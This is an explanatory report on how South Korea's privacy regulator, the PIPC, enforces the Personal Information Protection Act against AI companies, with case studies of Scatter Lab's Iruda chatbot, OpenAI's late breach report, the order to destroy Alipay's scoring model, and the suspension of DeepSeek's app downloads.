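# South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission and its enforcement of privacy law on AI

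## The commission, the privacy law and its enforcement powers

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) is South Korea's privacy regulator. It enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), a general law that binds companies, public bodies and individuals who handle personal data in their work, whatever technology they use. In recent years the commission has applied the law to AI. It has imposed an administrative fine on OpenAI, ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model and got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app.

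The commission came to supervise AI companies because PIPA, the privacy law it enforces, is so broad. No statute assigned it that role, and South Korea had no law on AI when the first AI cases arose. In KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), the English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, "processing" covers collection, storage, editing, use, disclosure and destruction. Copying web pages into a training set, training a model on customer records and keeping a chatbot's conversations all count as processing if the data identify a living person.

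According to the Korean chapter of Chambers' guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Kim & Chang, the AI Basic Act is a separate law that leaves personal data to PIPA. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets safety and transparency duties for AI providers.

### The 2020 reform

For its first nine years, the commission was an advisory body to the President, while several ministries and agencies enforced privacy law. On 5 August 2020, it became a central administrative agency with authority over its own organisation, staff and budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th*. The PIPC says it took over powers from three bodies: the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which had covered the public and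 private sectors generally; the Korea Communications Commission, which had covered online services; and the Financial Services Commission, which had investigated online businesses' handling of personal credit data. The Financial Services Commission still enforces the separate Credit Information Act, so a company with credit data may face both regulators.

The commission sits under the Prime Minister, but the Prime Minister's general power to direct government agencies does not cover its investigations and sanctions. The President appoints its nine members. The Prime Minister proposes the chair and vice chair, who serve full time. The chair proposes two more members, the President's party two and the other parliamentary groups three, so the government's side makes six of the nine nominations. However, commissioners serve three-year terms, may not belong to a party, and keep their posts unless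 they become unable to do the work, become legally disqualified or breach their legal duties.

The commission decides cases in plenary meetings, where it votes on corrective recommendations, corrective orders, administrative fines and penalties. A majority of the members must attend, and a majority of those present decides. When all nine seats are filled, five commissioners are enough to hold a meeting, and three of those five can decide a case. Panels of three may settle minor or repetitive matters, but only unanimously. The commission must give the company written notice before it opens an investigation and again before it imposes a sanction.

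Ko Hak-soo chaired the commission during much of its work on AI. Song Kyung-hee succeeded Ko and held the post through the legislative changes of 2026.

### The duties behind the AI cases

In *Korea's PIPA*, the legal scholar Greenleaf still ranks the Act as the toughest data privacy law in Asia. Its duties fall mainly on the data controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use personal data.

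A controller needs a legal basis whenever it collects or uses such data. Article 15 lists seven, including consent, performance of a contract with the person, and obligations under other statutes. A controller may also rely on its own legitimate interests, but only if these are "manifestly superior" to the person's rights and the processing stays within a reasonable scope. This last basis matters a good deal to AI developers because they cannot obtain consent from everyone whose name appears on the public web.

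Even when a controller has a valid basis for collecting data, Article 18 forbids it to use the data beyond the original purpose without separate consent or one of a short list of exceptions. A controller may still make a further use that is reasonably related to the original purpose, taking into account any disadvantage to the person and safeguards such as encryption. But a company with years of customer messages or payment records collected them to run a service, and training a model may be a different purpose altogether. *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (PIPC, 2026) describes this obstacle and announces special provisions that will let approved AI projects train on data collected in another context.

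The courts have read "use" widely. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2025, the director of a daycare centre had watched security footage to see whether teachers were on their phones, and then told others what it showed. Although the director never handed over the footage itself, the court found a use beyond the original purpose, according to Chambers, because "use" includes extracting information from personal data and using the result. The case did not concern AI, but after this ruling a developer would struggle to argue that training on people's records is not a use of them.

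Under South Korea's privacy law, a controller that asks for consent must tell people what data it will collect, why, how long it will keep it, and that they may refuse. It must also publish a privacy policy. If the controller transfers data to someone else, its obligations depend on whose purposes the transfer serves. When a contractor processes the data on the controller's behalf, which the law calls entrustment, the controller doesn't need consent, but it must disclose the arrangement and sign a written contract. A recipient that uses the data for its own purposes is a third party, and the controller needs consent or another legal basis to provide the data.

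Transfers abroad must meet further conditions. The controller can obtain separate consent, or rely on a treaty, the commission's certification of the recipient, or a commission finding that the destination country protects data adequately. It can also store data abroad or entrust them to a foreign contractor without consent if this is necessary for a contract with the user and it discloses the transfer. An AI service with servers in another country will usually need one of these grounds as soon as it has a Korean user.

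A controller must notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of a leak. It must also report the leak to the commission or to the Korea Internet & Security Agency if it passes certain thresholds. Since September 2026, controllers have also had to notify people in some cases where they know only that a leak may have happened. For children under 14, a controller that relies on consent must get it from a parent or other legal guardian.

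### From inspection to penalty

The mildest tool is the preliminary inspection, which dates from the 2023 amendment. The commission can inspect a controller it considers especially exposed to privacy incidents, without a complaint or a suspected violation. Song told parliament in October 2026 that the commission had begun such inspections in earnest that year (방, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "개인정보 제도, AI시대 부합 검토 및 개선"*, ZDNet Korea).

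If the commission finds a violation during the inspection, it can issue a non-binding corrective recommendation, which the company has ten days to accept or refuse. If the company accepts, it is treated under Article 63-2 as if it had received a corrective order, and it must report on how it carries out the changes. The company can refuse without going to court, but the commission may then open a formal inspection and send officials into its offices. Acceptance gives the commission a binding result quickly and lets the company avoid a longer investigation.

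The commission's corrective orders are binding from the start. An order can require a violator to stop the infringement, suspend processing temporarily, or take "other measures necessary" to protect personal data. The last category is open-ended and could allow remedies aimed at a model as well as its underlying data. A company can challenge an order through an administrative appeal or a lawsuit. The direct sanction for disobeying an order is an administrative fine of at most KRW 30 million (roughly US$20,000).

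Administrative fines (*gwataeryo*) apply to lesser breaches and are capped at fixed amounts. The maximum is KRW 30 million for failing to report a leak and KRW 10 million for failing to publish a privacy policy. These amounts are trivial for a large AI company, and the publicity may well hurt more, since the commission can publish its sanctions and order the company to do the same. The fine is binding, but if the company objects in writing, the matter goes to court.

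The harshest of the five tools is the penalty (*gwajinggeum*), which the commission can scale to revenue. Some English sources call both this and the much lighter administrative fine a "fine". The penalty applies to breaches of the main duties: processing without a legal basis, use beyond the purpose, unlawful transfers abroad, processing a young child's data without a guardian's consent, and leaks where the controller had not taken all the required security measures. The commission sets the amount based on factors such as the length of the violation, the profit from it and the company's cooperation. It cannot also impose an administrative fine for the same act.

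Companies can contest a penalty by administrative appeal or lawsuit, and they increasingly do. Chambers counts three suits against the commission in 2024 and seven in 2025 up to November. Over the same periods, the commission's total penalties under PIPA rose from KRW 61.1 billion to KRW 167.4 billion. The commission won an important case in January 2025, when the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed two online platforms' challenge to penalties of about KRW 100 billion over personalised advertising. The platforms appealed.

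Separately, the commission can refer suspected crimes to investigators. For example, providing personal data to a third party without consent or another legal basis carries up to five years in prison.

### The penalty ceilings

Before 2023, a penalty could reach 3% of the revenue related to the violation. An amendment that took effect that year raised the ceiling to 3% of total revenue, excluding any revenue unrelated to the violation. This shifted the burden of proof to the company, which now has to show which revenue is unrelated. Any revenue it cannot separate stays in the calculation.

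The National Assembly added a 10% ceiling on 12 February 2026. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea* dates the amended Act to 10 March and the start of most of its provisions to 11 September 2026. The higher ceiling applies in three situations, which the law firm Lee & Ko sets out in Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*:

- a company commits another violation, with intent or gross negligence, within three years of an earlier penalty;
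- a violation with intent or gross negligence affects at least 10 million people;
- a leak results from the company's failure to comply with a corrective order.

The first two situations cover any violation that can lead to a penalty, although a run of large data leaks prompted the change and Korean news coverage has presented it as a measure against leaks. A company that, through gross negligence, trained a model on the data of 10 million people without a legal basis would fall under the 10% ceiling even if nothing leaked. The third situation gives companies a stronger reason to comply with corrective orders than the KRW 30 million fine does. Since an accepted recommendation counts as an order, it also seems to cover companies that settled after a preliminary inspection.

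Suppose a company has total revenue of KRW 1 trillion and proves that KRW 400 billion of it came from an unrelated business. The ordinary ceiling is 3% of the remaining KRW 600 billion, or KRW 18 billion, and the higher ceiling is 10%, or KRW 60 billion. Under the rule before 2023, if the commission could tie only KRW 100 billion to the violation, it could have imposed at most KRW 3 billion.

These are maximums, and the actual amount depends on conduct. NewsTomato's *개인정보 유출 과징금 최대 매출 10%…티빙은 엄정 책임 요구* (2026) reports that late notice of a leak can increase a penalty by up to 30%, while earlier investment in data protection can reduce it by up to 40%, and a prompt response by up to 40% more. Companies that acted with intent or gross negligence cannot receive the reduction for investment, which rules it out in the first two of the 10% situations.

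The formula works poorly for a free AI service. If a company has no revenue, or the commission cannot practicably calculate it, the fine is instead capped at KRW 2 billion in ordinary cases and KRW 5 billion in cases that qualify for the 10% ceiling. If a company withholds its figures, the commission may use gross sales or estimate revenue from other evidence. The largest sanctions have come from leaks at established businesses with millions of paying customers. PIPC's *What's New* lists a record KRW 624.681 billion against the online retailer Coupang in 2026, more than four times the KRW 134.7 billion that a telecommunications carrier had to pay in 2025.

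### Companies abroad

Most of the companies behind the best-known AI services are foreign. PIPA, unlike the AI Basic Act, has no express clause on conduct outside South Korea, so the commission has relied on interpretation to cover such conduct. In an April 2024 guideline, it explained that it considers whether a business offers goods or services to people in Korea, whether its activities affect them, and whether it has an establishment in the country. A chatbot with a Korean-language service and Korean subscribers would easily meet the first test. But a guideline does not bind the courts, and a foreign company can still argue that the commission has read PIPA too broadly.

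Foreign controllers above certain size thresholds must also appoint a domestic agent, a person or firm in Korea that handles leak notices and gives the commission the documents it requests. If the agent breaks the law in these tasks, the violation counts as the controller's own. Under the 2023 text, the fine for not appointing an agent is at most KRW 20 million. The National Assembly passed changes to the agent rules in March 2025.

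The commission has treated foreign companies as subject to the full Act. In July 2024 it imposed a penalty of about KRW 2 billion on a Chinese e-commerce company that had sent customers' data abroad without valid consent. It has had less success with companies that refuse to deal with it. In November 2025 the operator of an online wiki refused repeated requests for documents, saying that its headquarters were overseas and Korean law did not apply, and the commission referred it to law enforcement. The maximum administrative fine for withholding documents is KRW 30 million. Song told parliament in October 2026 that the commission intends to introduce charges to compel cooperation with its investigations, along with penalties for hiding or destroying evidence.

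## Sanctions on Scatter Lab, OpenAI and Alipay

### Scatter Lab and the chatbot Iruda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, was the first AI company the commission sanctioned. Its chatbot Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it made vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. The commission opened an investigation on 12 January and announced its decision on 28 April, according to *South Korea*, an account by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

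PIPA has no rule against offensive speech, so the case depended on where Iruda's sentences came from. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected their users' conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. Between February 2020 and January 2021, the company trained the model behind Iruda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. In the same period, it put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so someone chatting with Iruda could receive a sentence that a real woman had typed to a friend.

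Scatter Lab had listed "new service development" in the privacy policies of both apps, and users supposedly agreed to it by logging in. The commission did not accept this as consent to use their messages for Iruda. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the commission found nobody could have foreseen from those words that their messages would be used to build and run a chatbot. It also found that such a vague phrase limited people's control over their data and could expose them to harm they could not predict. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. By the same reasoning, a phrase like "service improvement" in a company's terms would presumably not count as consent if the company later trained a model on its customers' records.

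The commission also objected to Scatter Lab's publication of 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, along with AI models, on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages had no surnames but still contained 22 given names, 34 locations, and details of people's gender and relationships. The commission treated them as pseudonymised data, meaning data that cannot be tied to a person without additional information. PIPA forbids a controller to give such data to third parties if it includes anything that could identify someone, and anyone could read the messages on GitHub.

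Other violations concerned the way Scatter Lab ran its apps. It had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and did not check ages at sign-up. FPF puts the number of children at more than 200,000. Scatter Lab had also processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent, kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and failed to delete or separately store the data of users inactive for over a year.

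Scatter Lab had to pay KRW 103.3 million (then about US$92,900) and comply with corrective orders for eight violations. The total consisted of a KRW 55.5 million penalty and a KRW 47.8 million administrative fine, according to the Yonhap news agency (quoted in Dissent, 2021, *Kr*). The total comes to about KRW 170 for each person whose messages the company used. The pre-2023 ceiling probably kept the penalty low, since a start-up's new chatbot is unlikely to have earned much.

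The commission consulted industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups before making its decision, and its chair at the time, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree". Yoon hoped the outcome would guide other AI companies, and the commission promised them a self-assessment checklist and on-site advice. Scatter Lab said it would carry out the corrective measures.

The users' own lawsuit took much longer. About 300 people were preparing to sue in January 2021, according to Kang in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the messages sufficiently and that training a chatbot was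 "scientific research", for which PIPA allows the use of pseudonymised data without consent. The first argument was hard to make because the messages still contained names and phone numbers. The second matters more to other developers, because a broad reading of "research" would exempt much commercial training from the consent rules.

The court awarded between KRW 100,000 and KRW 400,000 per person, hundreds of times the commission's sanction per user. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the lowest award, Scatter Lab would have owed KRW 60 billion, but only a small fraction joined the suit, so the actual total is far smaller. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company had appealed by mid-July 2025. The rejection of the research defence is therefore not yet final.

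### OpenAI's late report

The commission's case against OpenAI in July 2023 had nothing to do with training data. It concerned a software bug and a missed deadline.

A bug let some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, see other subscribers' details from 5 p.m. on 20 March 2023 to 2 a.m. the next day. It exposed names, email addresses, billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. It affected users around the world, including 687 in South Korea. OpenAI published a notice about the bug, and the commission opened an investigation that month on its own initiative.

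On 26 July, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance*, the commission imposed an administrative fine of KRW 3.6 million (about US$2,800) on OpenAI because it had not reported the leak to the Korean authorities within 24 hours of discovering it, as the law then required. The notice on OpenAI's website did not satisfy that duty. Many headlines presented the fine as a penalty for the leak itself, including The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*, although that article gives the correct reason.

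The commission did not hold OpenAI responsible for the leak itself. PIPA requires a controller to take security measures, but a leak does not prove that the controller failed to take them. According to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*, the leak involved a previously unknown bug in an open-source caching tool, which stored data temporarily to speed up OpenAI's service. After meeting with technical experts, the commission concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the precautions generally expected of a company in its position. Because of this finding, OpenAI also avoided a possible penalty based on its revenue.

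While it had OpenAI's documents open, the commission also compared the company's privacy policy and sign-up process with Korean law. It found several shortcomings:

- The privacy policy was available only in English.
- OpenAI had no separate step for consent and seemed to treat registration as consent.
- It did not explain clearly which contractors processed data on its behalf, or how it destroyed data.
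- It had not clearly named a domestic agent.
- It barred children under 13 from registering, but the Korean rule on guardians' consent covers 13-year-olds too.

None of these led to a sanction. The commission recommended that OpenAI check its own systems, take steps to prevent another leak, comply with PIPA and cooperate with future inspections. OpenAI replied that it was a new global service and committed to complying by 15 September 2023, when an amended version of PIPA took effect. The commission said it would monitor OpenAI's compliance and planned preliminary inspections of the main AI services, including ChatGPT.

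The fine appears to remain the commission's only monetary sanction on OpenAI. On 9 September 2026, the commission followed up on businesses that had done poorly in its 2025 evaluation of privacy policies. NewsTomato reports that the commission recommended improvements to OpenAI, DeepSeek, the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, Tesla Korea and Nike, but fined none of them. Wrtn had not answered questions from people trying to exercise their privacy rights. Tesla Korea had replied to Korean users in English, and DeepSeek in Chinese. OpenAI and Nike had told callers to email instead, then did not answer the emails.

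The commission told OpenAI and Nike to supervise their domestic agents more closely. OpenAI, which had no clear agent in 2023, now had one that did not handle complaints properly. That may be little improvement for a Korean user trying to get their data deleted, and three years of recommendations had not fixed the problem.

### How Kakao Pay's customer data reached Alipay

The largest of the three cases began with press reports that Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment app, was sending customers' data to Alipay without proper consent. Customers can use Kakao Pay to pay in Apple's App Store, and Alipay passed their payment information from Kakao Pay to Apple. Apple had also entrusted Alipay with technical work on the payment system and calculating a score for each Kakao Pay customer.

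Apple may bill a customer for several small purchases together, and by then the account may not have enough money. The "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score rated the likelihood of such a shortfall from 0 to 100 (Yun, 2025, *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data*).

According to the PIPC's press release (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay the data of all its users, then about 16 million people, three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day so that Alipay could calculate scores and update the model. By the end, the transfers had covered about 40 million people. When Apple asked for a particular customer's score, Alipay returned it.

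Each record had 24 items. Some identified the customer, including a phone number, an email address and an internal customer number, which Kakao Pay had hashed (converted into a fixed string of characters). Others helped predict whether the customer would run out of money: the date they joined, their balance, whether they had a verified bank account, and how often they had topped up, paid and sent money in the past seven days. Yun puts the total number of transmissions at about 54.2 billion, or some 1,350 per person.

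Fewer than 20% of Kakao Pay's users had registered it as a payment method with Apple, but the company sent everyone's data, including that of Android users. Alipay did not score the customers of any other Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts in this way. Apple evidently managed without such scores for those customers, so it is difficult to argue that the transfers were necessary for processing payments.

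On 22 January 2025, the commission sanctioned all three companies.

| Company | Violation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao Pay | Sent customers' data abroad without their consent | Penalty of KRW 5.968 billion; orders to make its transfers lawful and publicise the sanction |
| Apple | Did not tell users that it had entrusted their data to Alipay, or that the data went abroad | Penalty of KRW 2.405 billion; administrative fine of KRW 2.2 million; orders to correct its privacy policy and publicise the sanction |
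| Alipay | Built and ran a scoring model on data that it had received without users' consent | Order to destroy the model |

The commission treated Alipay as Apple's contractor. On this view, Kakao Pay was giving records to Apple, a third party with its own purposes, when it sent them to Alipay, so it needed its customers' consent. Apple also broke the law by not disclosing that it had entrusted data to Alipay. Its privacy policy named another payment company, NHN KCP, as a contractor for this kind of work but did not mention Alipay.

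Kakao Pay's penalty was about KRW 150 per person, slightly less than the per-person amount of Scatter Lab's sanction four years earlier. Kakao Pay still faced a separate review of the same transfers by the Financial Services Commission under the Credit Information Act.

### The order to destroy the model

Alipay paid no penalty, but the order it received attracted more attention than the penalties did. The commission reasoned that the NSF model was a product of unlawful transfers and that destroying it would address the root of the violation. If Alipay had only had to delete the customer records, it could have kept using a model built from them. The press release gives little detail on the legal basis, which was probably the catch-all power to order "other measures necessary".

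Two legal commentaries from 2025 treat the order as a turning point. Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, see a shift from punishing the misuse of data to targeting the products companies make from it. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the remedy works because it takes away the asset a developer hopes to profit from. Min notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally required the same thing, under the name "algorithm disgorgement", while European data protection authorities have so far concentrated on the underlying data. Min also contrasts the order with the Scatter Lab case, which established that PIPA covers training data but lacked the same "teeth".

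It is less certain how far the precedent reaches. The NSF model had a single function, and the commission traced it to one stream of unlawful data. Apple lost a way of screening customers when the model was destroyed, but the rest of the payment service was left intact. A general-purpose language model is a much harder case, because it may draw on billions of documents, of which only a small share contain personal data that the developer had no right to use, and millions of people may depend on it for unrelated tasks. The commission would have to explain why destroying the whole model was proportionate when filters, or retraining without the unlawful data, might protect people well enough, a question the Alipay decision does not answer.

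It is also unclear whether the order worked, because neither the commission nor Alipay appears to have said publicly whether the model still exists. The Alipay company in the case is in Singapore, where Korean inspectors cannot easily check, and it could easily keep a copy of the model. The administrative fine for ignoring a corrective order is too small to be much of a deterrent to a company of Alipay's size. The commission needs a way to verify that a model has been deleted, and until it publishes one, other developers can only guess how strictly it would enforce such an order.

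### Kakao Pay's challenge in court

Kakao Pay sued to overturn its own sanctions, arguing that Alipay had been its contractor. 손 (2026) reports in *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소* that the company said the customer data belonged to Kakao Pay, Alipay processed them on its behalf, and the transfers were essential to the service. If the court had agreed, Kakao Pay would not have needed consent to entrust the data to Alipay, though the rules on transfers abroad would still have applied.

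The Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the suit on 11 June 2026. It considered who gained from the arrangement and held that Kakao Pay had provided the data to a third party. 박 (2026) reports in *[뉴스줌인]카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다* that Apple benefited from the NSF scores. A contractor would have been serving Kakao Pay's purposes.

The court also found that the 24 items and the resulting score were separate in concept but the same information in substance. This ruled out a possible defense that Apple had received only the scores and never the records behind them. Together with the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the daycare director, which read "use" broadly, the decision makes it risky for a company to assume that a model's output falls outside privacy law just because the input stayed elsewhere.

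Kakao Pay's customers had consented to the use of their data for identification, authentication and settling bills. According to Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, the court held that this was not specific and clear consent to sending the data to Alipay or calculating a score. The judges pointed out that Kakao Pay had even sent data about people who did not use Apple's services, and found that the scoring had nullified customers' control over their own information. The commission had objected to Scatter Lab's "new service development" on similar grounds five years earlier.

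박 reports that the financial industry is alarmed. Banks and payment companies routinely rely on outside specialists for fraud detection, risk analysis, authentication and AI models, and they have generally regarded this as entrustment. Many of the AI services they are introducing, from customer support to credit scoring, run on another company's model or cloud servers. If courts treat these arrangements as provision to third parties, the companies will need fresh consent or another legal basis, and new services will take longer to launch. The Financial Services Commission has acknowledged that the line between entrustment and provision is unclear.

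The alarm seems somewhat overdone. The ruling gives a bank little reason to worry if it hires an AI company to spot fraud on its own accounts, because the bank is the one that benefits. The bank's position is much weaker if the AI company also uses the records to improve a model it sells to others, because the data then serve the AI company's purposes too. In its 2025 press release, the commission had already warned that a transfer stops being entrustment once the recipient takes on responsibility for the processing as a third party.

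Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June 2026, saying it wanted a clearer legal standard for entrustment in global digital services. The outcome could also affect Alipay, which the commission ordered to destroy the model because Kakao Pay had supplied the data unlawfully. A ruling that the transfers were lawful would undercut that reasoning.

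## The DeepSeek inspection and the suspended downloads

### The 2024 inspections of AI services

When it fined OpenAI in July 2023, the commission said it would inspect the main AI services. That November, it and the Korea Internet & Security Agency began inspecting six companies that develop large language models or build services on them: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the South Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. According to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*, the companies generally met PIPA's basic requirements. On 27 March 2024 the commission recommended improvements to all six.

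The commission's main concern was text that developers collect from the public web. Such text can contain credit card numbers and resident registration numbers, which are South Korea's national ID numbers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had not done enough to remove these before training. The commission asked for better filtering and offered to send the companies the addresses of web pages where it had found Korean citizens' data exposed.

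The inspectors also looked at what happens to users' conversations. AI companies employ people to read questions and answers and turn them into training data, and users had little way of knowing this when they typed something private. The commission recommended a clear notice about human review and an easy way to delete past inputs. MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) also lists requests for a button to report inappropriate answers and a process for fixing security flaws quickly.

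In June 2024 the commission finished inspecting four applications, as Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* describes. SK Telecom's assistant A. (pronounced "A-dot"), which summarises phone calls, kept no access logs for the system that stored the transcripts, so the commission recommended that it start keeping them. The commission told Snow, which generates profile pictures, to check whether outside software tools in its app were sending data elsewhere. The translation service DeepL had trained on users' text and let staff read it without making this clear, but it corrected the problem during the inspection and received no recommendation. VUNO, whose AI interprets medical images, had broken no rules on collecting or processing data.

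The March 2024 recommendations became known as the "enhanced protection measures". A year later, the commission asked DeepSeek to adopt them too.

### From launch to suspension

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025, shortly before its R1 model succeeded worldwide. It had no representative in the country, so the commission emailed its questions. The inquiry, sent on 31 January, covered DeepSeek's data flows, its legal basis for processing and any transfers abroad, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* by the legal researchers Christakis and Raj (2026). A week later the commission urged the public to use the service with caution. It was also seeking the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

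Several ministries, including those for defence and foreign affairs, blocked DeepSeek on their systems over security concerns. On 9 February the National Intelligence Service said that the app collected excessive amounts of personal data and could send chat records to servers owned by Chinese companies.

DeepSeek conceded that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. The commission judged that fixing the problems would take a long time and recommended that the company suspend the service until it had done so, according to a press release quoted in Fortune (2025). DeepSeek accepted, and its app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's App Store and Google Play on the evening of Saturday 15 February. The commission announced the suspension the following Monday.

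Nam Seok, who headed the commission's investigations, later said that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily and that the commission had imposed no measure, so the suspension was not a ban. This fits the February press release, according to which the commission had proposed the suspension but not ordered it.

The suspension stopped only new downloads. Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* reports that people who already had the app could keep using it, the website stayed open, and anyone with an app store account set to another country could still install the app. The commission said a full ban could be controversial before it had established that DeepSeek was liable. In the meantime, it could only advise existing users not to type personal information into the chatbot.

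### The findings and DeepSeek's repairs

The commission decided the case on 23 April 2025 and published its findings the next day. By then DeepSeek had fixed much of what the inspectors had criticised.

DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies, three in China and one in the United States, without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but said DeepSeek differed because it "failed to inform users or obtain permission" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). During the inspection, the company gave documents on the transfers to the commission. Its revised privacy policy named the four recipients and told users that they could refuse the transfers.

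One of the recipients was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek sent it information about users' devices and networks, along with the full text of their prompts. DeepSeek said that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance, and that DeepSeek used the cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required the contents of prompts. This is probably the most serious finding, because people type almost anything into a chatbot, including other people's secrets.

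DeepSeek blocked further transfers of prompts on 10 April, according to both Korea JoongAng Daily and Christakis and Raj, though Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March. If the April date is right, existing users' prompts kept going to Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks after the app left the stores. The suspension limited the number of people affected but did little for those who already used the service.

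DeepSeek also trained its models on users' prompts, along with open datasets and text from the web. Its competitors did the same but, unlike DeepSeek, let users refuse. DeepSeek's privacy policy mentioned only "service provision and improvement", which the commission considered too general. The commission had rejected a similar phrase from Scatter Lab four years earlier. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March, but training continues by default for everyone who does not object, so the company still needs a legal basis other than consent.

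At launch, DeepSeek's privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English, and it did not explain how the company destroyed data, what security measures it took or how to reach its privacy officer. On 28 March, DeepSeek submitted a revised policy with a section on Korea, and it published the Korean version a month later.

The original policy also listed users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms" among the data DeepSeek collected. The way a person types can help identify them, and the intelligence service had said this collection set DeepSeek apart from other chatbots. DeepSeek told the commission that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such data in any country. It then deleted the clause. The explanation is believable for a company that reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, but public accounts of the case offer little evidence for it beyond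 DeepSeek's word.

DeepSeek said it did not accept users under 14, but its sign-up process did not check users' ages. It added an age check during the inspection. It also fixed several security flaws, some of which concerned access to its development systems.

### Which recommendations became binding

Some headlines on 24 April described the outcome as an order or a sanction. At that point the commission had only made recommendations, of two kinds. It uses corrective recommendations for clear violations of the law and improvement recommendations where a violation is uncertain but it still wants a change. Asia Business Daily lists three corrective recommendations:

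- establish a legal basis for transfers abroad;
- immediately destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine;
- publish the privacy policy in Korean.

The commission's four improvement recommendations were that DeepSeek follow the enhanced protection measures of 2024, find and delete any data from children, strengthen security across all its systems, and appoint a domestic agent. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek had already named a local representative by late February, so it is unclear why the commission still asked for one in April. The first appointee may have been only a contact for the inspection.

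DeepSeek had ten days to accept the corrective recommendations, which would then bind it like an order. It had 60 days to report what it had done about both kinds of recommendation. According to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, the commission said it might open a formal investigation if the company refused.

The commission treated the 2024 measures, which include telling users how their data is used in training, as an improvement rather than a corrective recommendation. Article 63-2 turns only corrective recommendations into orders, so the rules on training carry less force. If DeepSeek withdrew its opt-out, it would apparently not be disobeying an order, although the commission could still open a new case under PIPA's general duties.

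On 28 April DeepSeek published its Korean privacy policy and put the app back in the stores, about ten weeks after removing it. Nam had said the company could decide for itself when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the corrective recommendations.

Accounts differ on how much DeepSeek accepted. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations and notified the commission on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls the acceptance partial but names no recommendation that DeepSeek rejected. The only matter it leaves open is the destruction of the prompts at Volcano Engine, which a commission official said they could not confirm until they received the relevant materials. "Partial" therefore seems to describe how much DeepSeek had visibly done by that day, and DeepSeek most likely accepted all three corrective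 recommendations.

### The follow-up and the missing penalty

Nam promised at least two follow-up checks, but the commission has published little about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. That day, the commission presented its findings, including DeepSeek's corrective steps, in the final round of a competition for the best examples of proactive administration. The competition gave the commission a reason to present the case favorably.

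Two weeks later the commission published a broader review. Of 108 corrective measures due in the first half of 2025, companies had completed 103 or submitted plans to do so, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). DeepSeek's 60-day deadline passed in late June, so its measures were probably among the 108. But the 103 include measures that were only planned, so we can't tell from the figure whether Volcano Engine destroyed the prompts. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

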